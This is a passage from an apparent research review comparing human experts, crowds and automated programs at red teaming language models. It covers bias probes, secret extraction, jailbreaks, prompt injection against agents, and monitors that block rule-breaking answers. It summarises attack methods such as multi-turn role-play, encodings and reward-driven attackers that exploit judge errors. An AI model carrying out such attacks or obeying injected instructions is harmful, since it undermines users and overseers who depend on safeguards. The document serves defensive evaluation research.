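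A later benchmark supports the concern about secular advice. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading models moral dilemmas based on respected texts from several religions. When the user's religion was unstated, the models gave secular, therapeutic advice, and every model failed some believers. When the user stated their faith in one line, the first answer was faithful to it, but the models often gave a more convenient answer if the user pressed for one. It is debatable whether the secular default is a failure, because there is no obvious reason for a model to assume a religion the user has not stated.

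### Cultural bias in nine countries

Singapore's 2024 exercise had more people, and experts had helped write its list of targets. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator, ran it with Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the 54 participants who came to Singapore were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and some also knew about AI. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six participants came from five institutions, including the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association.

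Before the event, the experts discussed biases in their home countries and voted on which mattered most. Their choices included subjects that an American list might omit or treat differently. India's experts chose caste, South Korea's chose physical appearance, and Vietnam's chose age, where the prejudice often favours older people. The participants then tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1. They had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model, and flag biased answers. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged answers as failures.

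| Type of bias | Accepted, English | Accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

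These percentages are shares of the answers that participants flagged, not of all their attempts. IMDA takes the higher percentages for regional languages as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but notes that participants' fluency also contributed. Some of the gap between 49% and 67% could also reflect who was judging. Staff connected with IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored those in that country's language. In STAR, members of a targeted group recognised more hate speech than outsiders did.

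Several failures depended on local knowledge. One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes. A reader who didn't know which ethnic group each name suggested would have seen an ordinary dialogue. The participant had to know the stereotypes to design the request, and that knowledge also helped in judging the response.

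In another case, Thai participants gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom that usually describes someone clever or experienced. The model repeated the insult. An automated attacker could generate many false definitions, but it would need a judge that had the correct one.

Experts also flagged some weak cases. A model asked to choose the prettiest of three people from different parts of South Korea picked the one from Seoul. The prompt required a single choice and listed the person from Seoul first, and IMDA suspects that models sometimes pick the first option. Reversing the order would have tested this. IMDA also questions a complaint about a model that suggested cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner, since many people there prefer a partner from their own region.

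The scoring rules also influenced the results. A failure was worth three points if it took one message but only one point if it took three, because the organisers wanted short prompts for a future benchmark. Participants needed only one message for 86.1% of the accepted failures. The exercise shows that models can produce biased answers to a single, fairly ordinary question, but it could not show much about biases that emerge in longer conversations. Bonus points for covering at least four of the five types of bias probably also spread the results more evenly across the types.

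### Leaked secrets in 14 countries

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that IMDA held a second exercise in January 2026 with the security company Terra Systems. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, and the exercise focused on leaked data instead of bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives the first observations. Participants tried to extract secret codes from seven simulated applications, in English and in regional languages. The most successful won prizes, which made participants more like competitors than hired experts.

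No cultural expert had to judge the results, because a participant either obtained the code or did not. Language skills still helped with the attack. One participant spent 1.09 hours and tried 58 techniques to extract a code in English. In Khmer, the same application revealed the code immediately when asked a simple question. IMDA suggests the model did not link different Khmer expressions for secret information. This is a single case, and if the participant had tried English first, practice could explain part of the difference. But a tester who spoke only English would have concluded the application was fairly hard to break.

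The applications also behaved inconsistently. One withheld its data when sent a message, then revealed it when sent the same message later. An expert who tries a message only once can therefore miss a failure that a less skilled person finds by repeating the message.

### Would lay people have missed these failures?

Developers choose the experts, the model version and the instructions, and they decide which findings to publish. Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022 that most organisations that red team their systems have strong reasons not to share what they find. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make an assessment more credible by reducing conflicts of interest. They also acknowledge that experts often have their own research or business interests, and that early access to a model can give them an advantage. An expert who values that access might hesitate to criticise the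 company that grants it.

None of the exercises described here made a fair comparison, which would give experts and lay people the same model, instructions and time, and then have both groups judge all the transcripts. Expertise would matter for judging if lay people produced dangerous answers that only the experts recognised, and for thinking of attacks if only the experts produced such answers. The faith leaders' workshop, for example, had no group of ordinary believers or non-believers, who might also have noticed that ChatGPT would pray for a priest but not a rabbi.

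Singapore's 2024 exercise had a second group of 308 people from seven countries, who tested models online over 12 days in December. The organisers did not intend this group as a comparison, but the figures for the two groups are very similar.

| | Experts in Singapore | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Answers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged answers that annotators accepted | 1,335 (60.4%) | 1,887 (60.8%) |
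| Accepted failures per person | 25 | 6 |

Annotators agreed with the online participants' flags as often as with the experts'. The experts found about four times as many failures per person, but they attended an organised event with training and set sessions, while online participants could log in at any time and may have spent only a few minutes. The online group also worked in one more language, Tamil, and may have included experts. IMDA breaks down only the experts' results by type of bias, so it is unclear whether the online participants found the same kinds of failure.

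## What automated attack generation finds

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a language model to write questions that drew 18,444 offensive replies from a single chatbot. That is more than ten times as many failures as the experts at Singapore's 2024 exercise produced. Programs can produce far more failures than people can, but most are of kinds that someone had already described, and many are near-copies of one another.

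### The attack loop

Most automated attackers repeat four steps. Suppose, as in NIST's pilot, that a chatbot must not reveal how a television series ends.

1. Propose: an attacking model writes a message, such as a half-finished sentence about the last episode.
2. Test: a program sends the message to the target and saves the answer.
3. Score: a judge model, a trained classifier or a simple text search decides whether the answer is a failure. Here, a search for the name of the character who dies would be enough.
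4. Revise: the system uses the score to improve the next message, or to retrain the attacking model.

Methods differ mainly in how they revise. There are four main families, though some systems combine them:

- Sampling and fine-tuning: the attacker writes a very large number of messages, and a program picks out those that worked. The attacker then sees them as examples or trains on them.
- Reinforcement learning: each message earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-earning messages more likely.
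- Search that rewards variety: a program stores attacks by type and tries to improve every type, instead of looking for the single best attack.
- Agents that choose among known techniques: the attacker receives descriptions of techniques that people have already found, such as role-play, and tries them alone or in combination.

Every family of automated attacks depends on the judge that scores its attempts. A judge that makes occasional mistakes gives a human red teamer some wrong results, but an automated attacker that is rewarded for a mistake will learn to trigger it again, which researchers call reward hacking.

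### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They also used Gopher to generate the attacks. They scored the chatbot's replies with a smaller classifier, which they had trained to detect offensive language using Facebook's 2020 Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

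The researchers gave the first attacker the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and had it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. This is called "zero-shot" generation because the attacker sees no examples. The researchers did not ask it for anything offensive, but the chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions.

The researchers then used these failures to build stronger attackers. The first, a "few-shot" attacker, wrote each new question from five earlier ones, picked by a program that favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies. A second was trained on the successful questions. A third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply was offensive.

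| Source of the questions | Share that drew offensive replies | Share that were offensive themselves | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

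The last column shows Self-BLEU, a measure of repetition based on how many words and short phrases the texts in a set share. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and took the highest score, so a set of identical questions would score 100.

The most successful attacker also produced the most repetitive questions. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it often led to an offensive reply. This tendency of an automated attacker to repeat one successful pattern is called mode collapse.

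Reinforcement learning encourages mode collapse because it maximises the average reward. If one kind of question earns more than any other, the attacker does best by asking only that. To limit the effect, Perez and colleagues penalised the attacker for drifting away from the way it wrote before this training. The training minimised

α × (penalty for drifting) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss)

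where the loss falls as the reward rises. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the share of questions that drew offensive replies, from 13.9% to 42.3%. But the share of three-word phrases that were distinct fell from 60.5% to 23.3%.

### Did the program and the crowd find different failures?

Perez and colleagues also put 2,598 opening questions written by crowdworkers for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue to the same chatbot. These drew offensive replies three times as often as the zero-shot questions did. About 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% of those from the 280-billion-parameter attackers. The researchers inferred that human and automated attacks expose different failures and so complement each other.

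These percentages do not support that conclusion, because they describe the questions and the failures are in the replies. Two very different questions can produce the same insult. The instructions also differed, since Facebook's workers were trying to provoke the chatbot and the heading DeepMind gave its attacker was neutral.

The share of offensive questions also depends heavily on the attacker's settings. The researchers tested a smaller, 7-billion-parameter few-shot attacker and varied how strongly it favoured successful questions as examples. Changing this setting alone raised the share of offensive questions from 6.8% to 36.1%, about the same as the crowd's.

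The questions that led to offensive replies provide stronger evidence. The paper's figures imply that about three quarters of the offensive replies to crowdworkers followed an offensive question, compared with about a sixth of those to the program's zero-shot questions. The crowdworkers mostly showed that the chatbot responded badly to provocation, while the program's questions mostly showed that it could offend someone who asked an innocent question. These are different problems for a developer, but crowdworkers with neutral instructions might have found the second one too.

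The researchers also listed the 100 noun phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in the crowd's dataset. This is partly because half a million questions and their replies will contain many phrases that 79,000 messages lack. New phrases are also weak evidence of new kinds of failure. For example, "stupid questions" was on the list, but a reply that complains about a user's stupid questions is an ordinary insult.

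The comparison of success rates was unfair to the crowdworkers. They had written their questions for other chatbots, while the reinforcement learning attacker trained on this chatbot's replies. The workers also had about seven messages each to provoke a chatbot, so they didn't need to attack in the first, and one of the opening questions in the comparison was "Hello, how was work today?"

### Rewarding attackers for variety

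Many later studies measure variety with embeddings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike Self-BLEU, it can detect similar attacks even when they share few words.

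Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained an attacker to get false statements from a version of GPT-3, with an extra reward for writing messages whose embeddings were far apart. Without the extra reward, 61 of 100 sampled messages were identical. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to get toxic text from the older model GPT-2. With the extra reward, a classifier rated 31% of the outputs toxic, compared with less than 1% without an attack. Without the reward, the attacker wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic. Mode collapse can therefore reduce an attacker's success as well as its variety.

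In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first collected thousands of different goals, then trained an attacker model to pursue them. For jailbreaks, they used a model to extract the goals from attacks that people had written for Anthropic. They rewarded the attacker for meeting its assigned goal and for staying close to an example attack. In the fullest version, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and was also rewarded for changing its style between attempts.

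The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity scores are based on cosine similarity, and a score near 0 means the attacks are nearly identical. For style diversity, the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so two requests for a satirical article would count as similar even if the articles were about different crimes.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Diversity | Style diversity |
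|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling its earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded for its goal and for staying near the example | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for changing style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The fullest version produced much more varied attacks, though somewhat fewer succeeded. But an attempt counts as successful in the table if OpenAI's content filter flagged the answer, whatever the attacker's goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only answers that met the assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker in the fourth row and 3% for the one in the last. These attackers had largely drawn out whatever answers the filter would flag, regardless of their goals, so the attacks achieved far less than the list of goals covered.

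Diversity scores can also be misleading. The attacker in the third row scored higher for diversity than the one rewarded only for success, but its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers.

### Filling a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role-play, with room for one attack in each of the 100 cells. In each round, a program picks an attack from the grid and a different cell for it. A model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, a judge model compares the target's answer with its answer to the attack already in that cell, and the program keeps the attack that drew the less safe answer.

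After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against two Llama models from Meta, and 98% worked against two other small models. These percentages cover only the 100 attacks left in the grid, not all attempts. Each cell had an average of 20 rounds, so the method could discard most failed attacks before anyone measured success.

The grid prevents an attacker from putting all its effort into one category, but it also limits what the attacker can find, because people choose the categories in advance. Moving attacks between cells raised the success rate, but neighbouring cells may then contain versions of the same idea. A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every attack that scores above a quality threshold instead of one per cell. This gives developers more examples without adding categories.

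### Attackers with invented identities

Real red teamers' backgrounds influence what they look for, so *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added invented personas to the automated attack method from *RainbowPlus*. Some personas were "red-teaming experts", such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In some versions, a model invented new personas during the search. Each version wrote 2,000 attacks on GPT-4o. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more varied.

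| Persona | Success per attempt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Newly invented experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Newly invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The expert personas succeeded more often, and the invented ordinary users produced the most varied attacks. Deng and colleagues also measured variety in what made attacks work. For each successful attack, they calculated how its embedding differed from that of the most similar failed attack, then averaged the distances between these differences. The invented ordinary users also scored highest on this measure, at 1.11, compared with 0.92 without a persona.

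This does not show that real experts succeed more often than members of the public. The "historical revisionist" persona did well partly by setting requests in the past, which was already one of the attack styles in the grid. GPT-4o was the attacker, judge and target, so any harm it could not recognise would have gone unrecorded. The researchers describe the personas as sometimes stereotypical and do not claim that they imitate people realistically.

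In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) combined personas with known attack techniques. They built on Tree of Attacks, an existing method that writes three variations of each promising attack, keeps the ten best and repeats this for up to ten rounds. Their version runs six of these searches at once, each with its own persona and two "strategy cards" that describe techniques such as role-play or deliberate misspelling.

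The attacks targeted GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and aimed to meet 50 harmful goals. With the same attacking model, the share of goals met at least once rose from 57.7% with the original method to 97.3% with the new one. Only 437 of the 6,740 attacks worked, or 6.5%. The new method also sent the target more messages, about 90 per goal instead of 56, so part of the gain may come from extra attempts. With a different attacking model, the original method met 88.7% of the goals, which left much less room for improvement.

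To measure variety, Morasso and colleagues checked how evenly the successful attacks were spread across techniques. They used the chi-square statistic

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the expected values assume that every technique is equally common. The statistic is 0 if use is perfectly even. It fell from 6.38 to 1.87, mainly because the original method had relied so heavily on role-play. Role-play still typically accounted for 30% to 50% of successful attacks.

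Giving the attacker only the strategy cards, which describe techniques that people already knew, raised the share of goals met by about 35 percentage points, nearly as much as the full method. The personas mainly increased the number of different attacks that worked for each goal.

Many of the attempts were also redundant. The researchers discarded about a third of the candidates for being too similar to others (cosine similarity above 0.75), and the share of goals met fell only to 94.6%.

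### Failures that are cheap to check

Automation works best when a program can recognise a failure reliably and an attack has many possible variants. Leaked training data is one example. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to their 500,000 questions for any run of 13 words that also appeared in Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 replies that contained one. In 821 of these, the passage had appeared in the training data only once. The search reused replies they had already collected, so it needed no new attacks.

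They also had the attacker write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 of its replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers it gave, 479 were in the training data, and about 200 of those were helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave these in the wrong context, and it presented a hospital's number as its own. Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, a developer can automatically check such details against the training data, which outsiders usually cannot see.

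Programs can also find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Perez and colleagues asked the chatbot the same questions about hundreds of groups and compared how often its replies were offensive. Replies about white men were offensive more often than replies about Sufi Muslims or Jains. The researchers suspect the cause was the chatbot's written instructions, which a developer could correct.

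Prompt injection is harder to check, because following an instruction may be right for one user and wrong for another. Beutel and colleagues solved this by having a model write a yes-or-no question for each goal, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise. An untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts. One trained with these questions and a reward for varying its attacks succeeded in 42%, and its attacks were almost as diverse (scoring 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the untrained attacker). Unlike with jailbreaks, the attacker kept to its goals, because only achieving them counted as success.

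In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this approach extends to goals the attacking model wasn't trained on. At NVIDIA, they trained a small model on 15 goals, mostly concerning insults, toxicity and sexual content, then tested it on six technical ones, including malware and code that calls for software packages that don't exist. A larger model wrote specific examples of each goal and suggested ways to disguise the request.

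| Goals | Success per attempt before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| New | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training helped much less with the new goals, although a version trained against a different target reached 37.8%. The two rows are not directly comparable, because a judge model scored the practised goals, while pattern-matching programs scored most or all of the new ones. On some new goals every attack failed because the larger model, while writing examples, had changed the goal so much that the program was checking for something else. The trained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

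### Failures without a reliable scorer

False statements are much harder to check than phone numbers. Casper and colleagues first tried a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. The trained attacker got GPT-3 to produce text that this classifier rated false 95% of the time, but the text was not particularly likely to be false. Much of it described violent events and made no claim that could be true or false, so the attacker had learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

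The researchers then paid people to label 20,000 statements from GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. When they used a classifier trained on these labels, the share of outputs it rated false rose from 30% to 74%, and many of the outputs concerned American politics. This worked better, but many outputs were garbled, and the classifier had correctly identified only 44% of the false statements in a test. The rise therefore shows that the attacker got the model to produce more text that the classifier rated false, but the 74% is not a count of false claims. When the researchers replaced the human labels with labels from ChatGPT, the attacker again learned to fool the classifier.

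A scorer can detect exactly what it should and still count harmless results as successes. Padmakumar and colleagues used a program to detect hidden codes that control a computer terminal. Some of these codes are dangerous, but others only change the colour of text, and the program counted both as successes. Someone who knows terminals would have to separate the dangerous codes from the harmless ones.

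A scorer can also learn irrelevant patterns from its training data. Perez and colleagues used a classifier trained on conversations in which the crowdworker always wrote first. It learned to associate offensive language with whoever opened the conversation, and initially flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. The researchers corrected this by adding "Hello" before each question.

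Bias is even harder to judge, because people disagree about it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model may work poorly on subjective questions such as bias against marginalised groups. If a judge model lacked the local knowledge to flag the prisoners' dialogue from Singapore's exercise, an automated attacker could produce thousands like it and earn no reward.

No scorer exists for a harm that nobody has named. The 500,000 questions in the Gopher experiment may well have elicited bad medical advice, but the classifier checked only for offensive language.

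### New failure classes or new wordings?

The 2026 studies show that models can write new attacks, combine techniques and adapt to goals they have not practised. The studies provide little evidence on whether models can identify new classes of failure, because people chose the goals. Morasso and colleagues took their 50 goals from an existing benchmark, and Padmakumar and colleagues took theirs from an established security testing tool. Some successful attacks in the Morasso study matched none of the listed techniques, so the attacker may have found new ones, but each of those attacks still pursued one of the 50 goals.

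Older experiments came somewhat closer. In the study by Casper and colleagues, the attacker converged on political falsehoods, although almost none of the statements that people had labelled false were about politics. This was a new subject, but within a class that the researchers had already defined. Perez and colleagues had a model list groups of people whom the chatbot might treat unfairly, to find ones they hadn't thought of themselves. The list went beyond the usual categories, but it also included gnomes and people who like brunch, and the researchers recommended that people review any biases found this way.

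Once someone describes a new failure in ordinary language, the system that Padmakumar and colleagues built already does most of the remaining work, producing examples, disguises, attacks and scoring rules. A current model could probably suggest new failures for such a system. A fair test would compare its suggestions with existing lists of harms and with failures that people propose for the same product. Someone would still have to judge which suggestions are real failures, as with the faith leaders' complaint about missing referrals to clergy.

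## Comparisons of people and programs on the same targets

People have beaten programs in most direct comparisons, but much of their lead came from having longer conversations or greater numbers. Most of the evidence comes from four studies: *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Guo and colleagues (2026), and *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026). The last of these used two programs and a team of hired experts to attack a new defence against prompt injection. The human attackers differed widely across the four studies.

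| Study | People | Experience | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* | Professional red teamers, at least six per defence | Most had tested three or more leading language models before release | A small Llama 3 model with four different defences |
| Guo and colleagues | 127 paid remote workers in the United States | High school diploma to doctorate, in varied fields | GPT-5-Mini, before and after extra training |
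| *The Attacker Moves Second* | More than 500 competitors | From beginners to highly skilled | Several models, with and without defences |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven paid experts from a specialist company | Considerable experience of attacking AI | Four models acting as banking assistants |

Only Guo and colleagues used a general paid workforce. The seven experts were professional red teamers who specialized in attacking AI rather than in banking. None of the four studies recruited domain experts as a group.

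In all four, the researchers also chose the attackers' goals in advance, so the success rates show who reaches known failures more often, not who would discover a new one.

### Long conversations against single messages

People outperformed programs by the widest margin in the 2024 study, in which red teamers and six programs tried to elicit the same 240 harmful HarmBench behaviours. The targets were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had modified to resist attack. Two of the defences, RR and LAT, act on the model's internal activity to make it less likely to start producing harmful content. A third, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer.

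Each red teamer had 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The researchers also pooled the results of the six programs, counting a behaviour as a success if any of them achieved it.

| Defence | Red teamers | Best single program | Any of six programs | Red teamers' lead over all six |
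|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 19.6 points |

All six programs sent a single message, while the red teamers could continue a conversation until their time ran out. Of the red teamers' successful attacks, 91.6% took more than one message. Counting the fourth defence, CYGNET, they succeeded in 685 of 960 combinations of behaviour and defence. Only about 57 of those successes, or about 6% of all combinations, took a single message. The six programs together averaged 29% on the three defences in the table.

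This doesn't mean the programs wrote better single messages, because the red teamers had no reason to fit an attack into one message, and some of their longer attacks might have worked in a shorter form. The study also can't show how people would compare with a program that holds conversations. The researchers considered including one, Crescendo, but its code was not yet public.

Several other differences affected the comparison, and they did not all favour the same side:

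- The red teamers could change how random the model's answers were, and the programs could not.
- The programs ran with their default settings, while the red teamers adapted to each defence.
- Two of the programs could see inside the model, and the red teamers saw only its replies.
- A red teamer's success counted only if the red teamer, a reviewer and a judge model all agreed. The judge model rejected between 6% and 12% of the attacks that reviewers had accepted.

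The researchers describe human red teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than these programs, so a comparison at equal cost might have had a different result.

### Did the red teamers reach different failures?

On a fixed list of behaviours, one attacker can achieve some that another misses, and the totals set limits on how often this happened. Against LAT, the red teamers achieved 181 behaviours and the programs 24, so the red teamers achieved at least 157 that the programs missed. Against DERTA, the red teamers achieved 211 and the programs 164, so the red teamers achieved at least 47 that the programs missed. The red teamers failed on only 29 behaviours against DERTA, so the programs achieved at most 29 that the red teamers missed.

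The researchers found that harassment and bullying were harder for the programs to elicit than for people. But this category contains only 21 behaviours, so each one changes its success rate by almost five percentage points. Even the largest category, misinformation, has only 54. One red teamer's comments suggest a possible reason for the difference. They had often used a game of opposites to get insults out of CYGNET, found that LAT was almost immune to it, and switched to asking for a particular tone of voice. A program running on default settings could not adapt to a defence in this way.

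Automated results would also have misled a developer who was choosing between the defences. To the programs, RR and LAT looked about equally strong. The red teamers broke LAT on three quarters of the behaviours and RR on about half. In its makers' own tests, CYGNET had resisted every comparable automated attack, yet the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours. (The researchers took CYGNET's automated results from the original paper, which may have given the model different background instructions.)

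The red teamers also noticed a failure that the study did not count. With the RR defence, certain words made the model produce gibberish, even in reply to innocent questions. One tester gave the example of asking what doctors do, because the answer would eventually mention disease. Others complained that the defended models refused harmless requests, and one said they would not want to use any of them.

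The programs' scores counted only harmful answers, so a model that produced nothing but gibberish would have received a perfect score. People noticed the problem because they were trying to hold a conversation. However, their remarks come from an optional survey, and a program could have been written to measure the same problem. Guo and colleagues, for example, ran automated tests of whether their model refused permitted requests.

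### A biology test without biologists

Subject knowledge could matter more in the 2024 study's biosecurity test, in which red teamers without technical experience in the field attempted 43 questions. The researchers had applied unlearning, a technique that aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The red teamers found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and let them choose which questions to attempt. The red teamers spent 240 hours in total, more than five hours per question.

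The red teamers' success rate was still 25.6 percentage points (11 questions) higher than that of the six programs combined, and 39.6 points higher than that of the best single program. But the red teamers succeeded less often here than against any of the four defences in the main test. The researchers suggest that attackers may need specialist experience to recover highly technical knowledge.

Another possible explanation is that unlearning removed some of the answers altogether, in which case a biologist could not have extracted them either. Having biologists attempt the same 43 questions could help separate the two explanations, but the researchers left work with specialists for the future. The result does show that professional red teamers can recover some technical information in a field they don't know, given enough time and questions with checkable answers.

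### Programs that adapt to a defence

The six programs in the 2024 study were a weak test of what automated attacks can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* later tested Circuit Breakers, the defence that the 2024 study calls RR, using an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning specifically against it. The model succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench behaviours tried. In the 2024 study, human red teamers had succeeded on 51.7% and the six programs together on 8.3%.

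The newer attacker had 160 attempts at each behaviour (32 sessions of five), before counting any repeated rounds of training, and received the target's reply and a score after each attempt, whereas a person in the earlier study had half an hour. The two studies may also have used different versions of the defended model. The result therefore doesn't prove that the program was more skilful than the people, but it does show that the large gap in 2024 was between people and the particular programs tested then.

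Guo and colleagues tested the same hardened model against human attackers and an adaptive program. Both had to make the model break a rule in a higher-priority message, such as a ban on certain words. A short script checked each answer, so neither needed subject knowledge to cause or recognise a failure.

The extra training had cut the share of tasks on which the workers succeeded from 36.2% to 11.7%. The researchers then added a monitor, a second copy of the hardened model that checked each answer and blocked any it classified as breaking the rules. With the monitor, the workers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks and in 0.2% of attempts.

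The monitor's benefit is less certain than the training's. The workers succeeded on about 31 of 265 tasks without the monitor and 19 of 268 with it. If the monitor made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, even assuming the tasks were independent.

The automated attacker started as a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. It earned a reward whenever the hardened model broke a rule, and the hardened model did not change. The attacker's success rate began low and climbed throughout training, but much more slowly with the monitor in place.

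The study therefore supports a comparison of direction. Both the workers and the program found ways past the extra training, and both did worse when a monitor was present. It doesn't support a ranking of the two, for several reasons:

- The workers' rate depends on how many attempts they made, and the program's on how long the researchers continued its training.
- The program could apply what it learned from one task to thousands of others, while each worker had only ten assignments.
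- The workers apparently attacked only the 19 task types with a single rule. The program also attacked tasks that combined as many as six rules.
- The program attacked only the hardened model, so there is no figure for how it would have done against the original.

Testing a model only against a fixed set of automated attacks can hide remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's hardened model resisted all of the prompt injections in an internal collection, up from 44% before training. Workers who could revise their attacks still beat the same model on more than one task in nine, though the two tests used different tasks.

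The study doesn't show whether workers and programs break different rules, because it reports the workers' results only as totals for each system, not by type of rule.

### How much of the lead is pooling

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, competitors and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, which combined different models with different defences. In each scenario, an AI agent was carrying out an everyday task, such as looking up an event in a calendar, and the attacker used prompt injection to try to make it do something else, such as send an email to a stranger.

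The automated search stored and rewrote its most promising attacks, and could send the target up to 800 messages per scenario.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| All competitors together | 100% |
| Best competitor who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |
| The other two competitors who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The competitors as a group were 31 percentage points ahead of the search program. The best competitor alone was six points ahead, or about two scenarios, so pooling the competitors' results accounts for about four fifths of the group's lead. The six-point comparison still favours people, because it picks the best of three competitors after the fact. The program beat each of the other two.

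The researchers ran the search only once per scenario. They expect that several independent runs would have helped a lot, because results varied widely between runs. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in 90% of scenarios, and at least one of three in 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others and the search might fail every time in the hardest ones.

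In some challenges, very few submissions succeeded. Against two settings of GPT-5 protected by a filter, the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%, yet the researchers report that competitors beat every challenge in the competition. These averages are a poor guide to what a skilled person can do because they include submissions from beginners and from people who sent the same text repeatedly.

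The researchers describe people as more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 messages. If this counts only that person's messages, the group's total could have been far larger. For example, 500 people sending 50 messages each would send 25,000. The automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 messages, so restarting it might have helped more than continuing.

Other conditions put the competitors at a disadvantage. They didn't know whether a defence was present, whereas the search received the confidence scores of the filters it had to evade. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and the prize for the shortest prompt gave them a reason to return to scenarios they had already solved. The best competitor might have solved more than 75% of the scenarios with a fixed number of attempts at each.

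At least one person succeeded in each of the roughly nine scenarios where the search failed. Many of these scenarios probably involved GPT-5 Mini. On a larger set of tasks, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time against that model, depending on the defence, and between 71% and 100% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who relied on this search alone would therefore have missed successful attacks mainly on GPT-5 Mini, the more resistant model, where they were already rare.

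These were known kinds of failure in additional places. The search used many techniques, including encodings, other languages and fake system logs, but the researchers noticed none that was completely new.
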